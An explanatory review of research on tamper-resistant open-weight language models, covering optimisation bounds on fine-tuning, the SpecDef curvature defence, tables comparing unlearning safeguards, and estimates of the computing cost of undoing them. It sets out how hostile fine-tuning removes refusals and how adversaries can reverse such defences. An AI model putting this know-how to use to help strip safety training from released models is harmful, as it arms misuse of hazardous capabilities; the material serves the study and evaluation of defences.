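Tse and colleagues, in a framework from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. They say Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and to the public only after safety evaluations, but they don't specify whether those evaluations included fine-tuning. They also recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, the post-training method or the model's access to tools changes materially.

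## How far fine-tuning can be slowed down

Many safeguards that failed independent tests had at least delayed hostile fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses optimisation theory to study how long a delay anyone could build into a model's weights. The number of gradient steps fine-tuning takes depends on how far the weights have to move and how sharply the loss curves.

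### What sets the number of steps

Suppose the fine-tuner starts from the released weights θ and heads for a minimum φ*. Their loss L_in is β-smooth, which makes β an upper limit on its curvature. With steps of size 1/β, the run finds a point where the gradient is no larger than ε within

$$k=\frac{\beta^2\,\lVert\theta-\phi^*\rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. A smaller ε means that the fine-tuner wants to get closer to a flat point before stopping.

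In the proof, each step lowers the loss by more than ε²/2β as long as the gradient is larger than ε. The whole run can lower the loss by at most ½β‖θ − φ*‖², because the gradient is zero at φ* and grows at a rate of at most β on the way back to θ. Dividing this maximum by ε²/2β gives k.

Faster methods depend less on the curvature. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Nesterov's accelerated gradient method gets within ε of the lowest loss in about √(2β‖θ − φ*‖²/ε) steps. Doubling β raises this number by only about 41%, whereas it quadruples the earlier number.

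Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough. A safeguard needs a guarantee that fewer steps are never enough, which these formulas don't provide. In the one-weight example, a single step of size 1/β reaches the minimum, however large β is.

Plain gradient descent is slower when the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature is 1 in the direction the fine-tuner needs to move and 1,000 in a second direction. Any step size above 0.002 makes the run diverge in the second direction. With a step size of 0.001, each step covers a thousandth of the remaining distance in the first direction, so covering 99% of it takes about 4,600 steps. If both curvatures were 1, a single step with a step size of 1 would be enough.

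### Why distance and bad minima offer little

Henderson and colleagues hoped to trap hostile fine-tuning in a poor minimum. Rosati and colleagues consider this unpromising because earlier research suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. Finding one is also computationally intractable, and training methods with enough noise can escape it.

They also expect little benefit from starting fine-tuning further from a good solution. Pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have worked badly. Distance can also matter much less than the general formula suggests. In the one-weight example with a step size of 0.1, starting ten times as far away adds only about ten steps.

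That leaves curvature. These are reasons for pessimism about the other two routes, but they don't prove that nobody could make them work.

### How SpecDef raises the curvature

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, changes a few of a model's weight matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. If part of the Hessian H is a product ABC, where B is a weight matrix, then

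$$\sigma_1(H)\;\ge\;c_1c_2\,\sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_s(C).$$

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, and σ_r and σ_s are chosen singular values of the other two factors. c₁ and c₂ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the matrices' directions align. If nothing else on the right is zero, the developer can make the sharpest curvature as large as they like by increasing σ₁(B). In a small random network, increasing σ₁(B) from 1 to 1,000 raised the sharpest curvature from 1.5 to 580 on average.

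SpecDef adds a layer that cancels the extra stretch, so the model's outputs stay the same. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 1 could instead multiply it by 0.001 and then by 1,000. Adding 0.001 to the first number would then double the output. With enough stretch, any training step large enough to teach the model anything makes it diverge.

SpecDef does not simulate fine-tuning. It changed ten layers of gpt-oss-20b in under 15 seconds, whereas TAR needed tens of thousands of simulated fine-tuning steps. Scores on four general tests changed by at most one point with multipliers from 1,000 to a billion.

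In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had already unlearned hazardous biology. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain it on WMDP questions broke the model within about a dozen steps. When they fine-tuned a model on harmful answers, the multiplier had to be a million for the model to break every time. With a large enough multiplier, three optimisers designed to account for curvature didn't get around the defence.

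SpecDef is counted as a success when fine-tuning breaks the model, but it blocks all fine-tuning, so a customer with harmless data would get a broken model too. Storing the weights at lower precision, as many people do to run models on smaller machines, also made the protected models unstable. If the multiplier is too small, SpecDef can even speed up hostile fine-tuning, because it enlarges the gradients without making training diverge.

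### How quickly earlier safeguards fail

Rosati and colleagues also compared ten earlier safeguards, only some of which were designed to resist fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on about 1,000 WMDP biology questions and counted the steps until it answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly. They stopped after 510 steps. The table gives averages over three runs at three of the five step sizes they tried. ELM, GradDiff and SimNPO are also unlearning methods.

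| Model | Accuracy at start | Steps needed, smallest step size | Intermediate step size | Largest step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | over 510 | 63 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 66 | 46 |
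| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | over 510 | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 | 223 | 50 |
| Filtered training data (different base model) | 40.8% | – | – | 126 |

At the smallest step size, most of the safeguards look effective. At the intermediate step size, TAR lasted about four times as long as the undefended model, while RMU lasted barely longer than the undefended model. GradDiff's average of 223 steps is misleading, because the reported spread implies that one run never reached the target and the other two took about 80 steps each.

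The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because O'Brien and colleagues' model is smaller and weaker than Llama. The proper control would be the unfiltered version of their model, which the comparison doesn't include. At a somewhat smaller step size, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

The 60% target may also make relearning look easier than it is. Shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer work on some questions in the full biology set, so a model fine-tuned on that set can get much of the way to 60% by learning patterns in how the answers are written. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that can be answered with shortcuts and fine-tuned mostly on biology text, which may explain part of the difference between their results and these.

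### The limit

Rosati and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable adversary can undo this class of defence with an amount of computation that grows linearly with model size. Strengthening SpecDef by raising its multiplier helps only a little, because in a test on one layer the adversary's extra computation grew with the logarithm of the multiplier. In a small language model with SpecDef in every layer, undoing the strongest version they tried raised the time per training step only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

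The proof covers methods that slow training by raising the curvature without limit for all data. It assumes that inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices can magnify changes only by a limited factor, which is roughly true of current language models. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can make the curvature unlimited, and an adversary who has the weights can change them. The adversary also has to recognise the defence, but AI systems that are good at machine learning engineering can increasingly help with that.

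At one point the paper extends this conclusion to any method that lengthens hostile fine-tuning, but its own measurements support a narrower one. TAR, RMU, RepNoise and the other safeguards built on Llama had singular values close to those of the original model, so they don't work by raising curvature. They seem instead to flatten the loss on the hazardous data. Rosati and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule out such methods as a class.

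The evidence that those other methods also only delay fine-tuning comes from experiments. When Zloczower and colleagues continued hostile fine-tuning for three passes through 9,000 examples, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The researchers argue that such defences are designed for a limited attack, such as a short simulated run or a small change in the weights, and that nothing maintains the protection once training goes further.

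One combination of defence and model held up. VAA, which trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout the hostile fine-tuning. But VAA had already lowered the model's general accuracy from 66% to 43% before this fine-tuning began. Each result comes from a single run, and a longer run might have ended differently.

Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to encryption, and to hardware that verifies what it runs, for real security guarantees. Users could then no longer run the model independently, so its weights wouldn't be open in the usual sense. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods for computing on encrypted data are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.

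### Whether missing knowledge escapes the limit

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data doesn't rely on raising curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that relearning can be fast even if the weights have zero mutual information with the excluded data, meaning that knowing the weights reveals nothing about the data.

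Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs ax. At a = 0 the output is always 0, which carries no information about the answer. The fine-tuning loss is ½(a − 1)², so one gradient step of size 1 takes a to 1 and the model is right every time. Missing information alone therefore can't guarantee that relearning is always slow. The example doesn't show that relearning is fast in practice, because a working knowledge of virology requires far more than one number.

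They also tested the models of O'Brien and colleagues. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, and some of them learn faster than others. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology questions after 293 steps of fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. "Rewritten" means the researchers changed the weights without changing the model's outputs.

| Model | Questions used for fine-tuning | New questions |
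|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions it had trained on. The slowed unfiltered model did worse than the original filtered one on new questions. The paper concludes from this that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance after accounting for such rewriting.

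That claim goes further than the results. The rewritten filtered model was still six points behind on new questions, which are the better measure of regained knowledge. The comparison also lacks an unfiltered model rewritten to learn faster. The paper argues that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model, so a fair test would compare the fastest filtered model with the fastest unfiltered one. Elsewhere the paper claims only that filtering can still be useful, even though it can't certify resistance by itself.

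When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, fine-tuners may still be limited more by the data they can get than by the number of training steps they can run, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is in practice.

### What a delay costs the fine-tuner

The computing cost of undoing a safeguard is the number of steps multiplied by the price of a step. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With N weights, B tokens per step, and hardware that performs F operations per second at a price of p per second,

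$$\text{cost}=K\cdot\frac{6NB}{F}\cdot p$$

for K steps. Take a model with 8 billion weights and 30,000 tokens per step, the average in O'Brien and colleagues' longest run. One step takes 1.44 × 10¹⁵ operations. A graphics card that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs 7.2 seconds for it, and at $3 an hour that costs 0.6 cents.

| Steps withstood | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| 30 (undefended Llama) | $0.18 |
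| 126 (TAR) | $0.76 |
| 10,000 | $60 |
| 1.7 million | $10,000 |

TAR's extra 96 steps would therefore cost the fine-tuner less than a dollar. The real runs cost less because each step used only six short questions. A fine-tuner who needed forty attempts to find good settings would still pay about $30 to defeat TAR. Skilled work and suitable data may cost much more than the computing, so a developer who relies on delay should estimate those costs too.

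### Larger models and falling prices

The cost of each step is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model with 800 billion weights would cost about 60 cents per step. It is unclear whether it would also need as many steps, and there seems to be no published measurement of how the number of steps changes with model size for any one safeguard. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they could need fewer steps. If the number of steps were inversely proportional to the square root of model size, a model 100 times as large would cost only ten times as much to retrain.

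The available results, including those from *TamperBench*, don't suggest that size alone protects a model. Rosati and colleagues removed the refusals of gpt-oss-20b in as few as 70 steps. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which learn more efficiently, will need more thorough data filtering.

Tamper resistance also weakens over time, because computing gets cheaper while the released weights stay the same. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. The cost of undoing a safeguard then has to start at about $27,000 to stay above $10,000 for three years. If better training methods also cut the required computation by two-thirds each year, it has to start at about $740,000. The second figure may be too high, because many such improvements apply to training new models and may not help someone fine-tune an existing one.

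As training new models gets cheaper, the most a safeguard can achieve also falls, because an adversary can train a comparable model without one. At the prices above, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models from scratch would cost about $95,000. That cost would fall below $10,000 in just under seven years at the slower rate and in about 19 months at the faster one. A frontier model costs far more to train, but that cost falls in the same way. A safeguard can still give people time to prepare for when the capability becomes widely available, provided no one else releases a similar model without the safeguard.

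### What modest friction is worth

The limit theorem assumes an adversary, but a customer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Rosati and colleagues therefore think slowing training could be useful when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. It could make accidental loss of safety less likely, or keep later reinforcement learning from teaching a model unsafe ways to earn rewards. They expect it to deter only adversaries with little skill or money.

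When the damage is accidental, the value of a delay depends on how long customers train. Suppose fine-tuning on harmless data normally weakens a model's refusals after 500 steps, and a safeguard extends this to 2,000. The safeguard protects a customer who trains for 1,000 steps but not one who trains for 5,000. Ordinary customers don't keep training until the safeguard fails, as a hostile fine-tuner would, so a developer can use typical run lengths to estimate how many customers the delay would help.

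SpecDef suits only a developer who wants people to run a model without fine-tuning it. Customers who fine-tune need a method that slows the loss of safety without slowing the learning of their own task, and SpecDef slows both because it raises the curvature for all data. Rosati and colleagues suggest tying the sharp directions to particular kinds of data, so that training becomes difficult only on those data.
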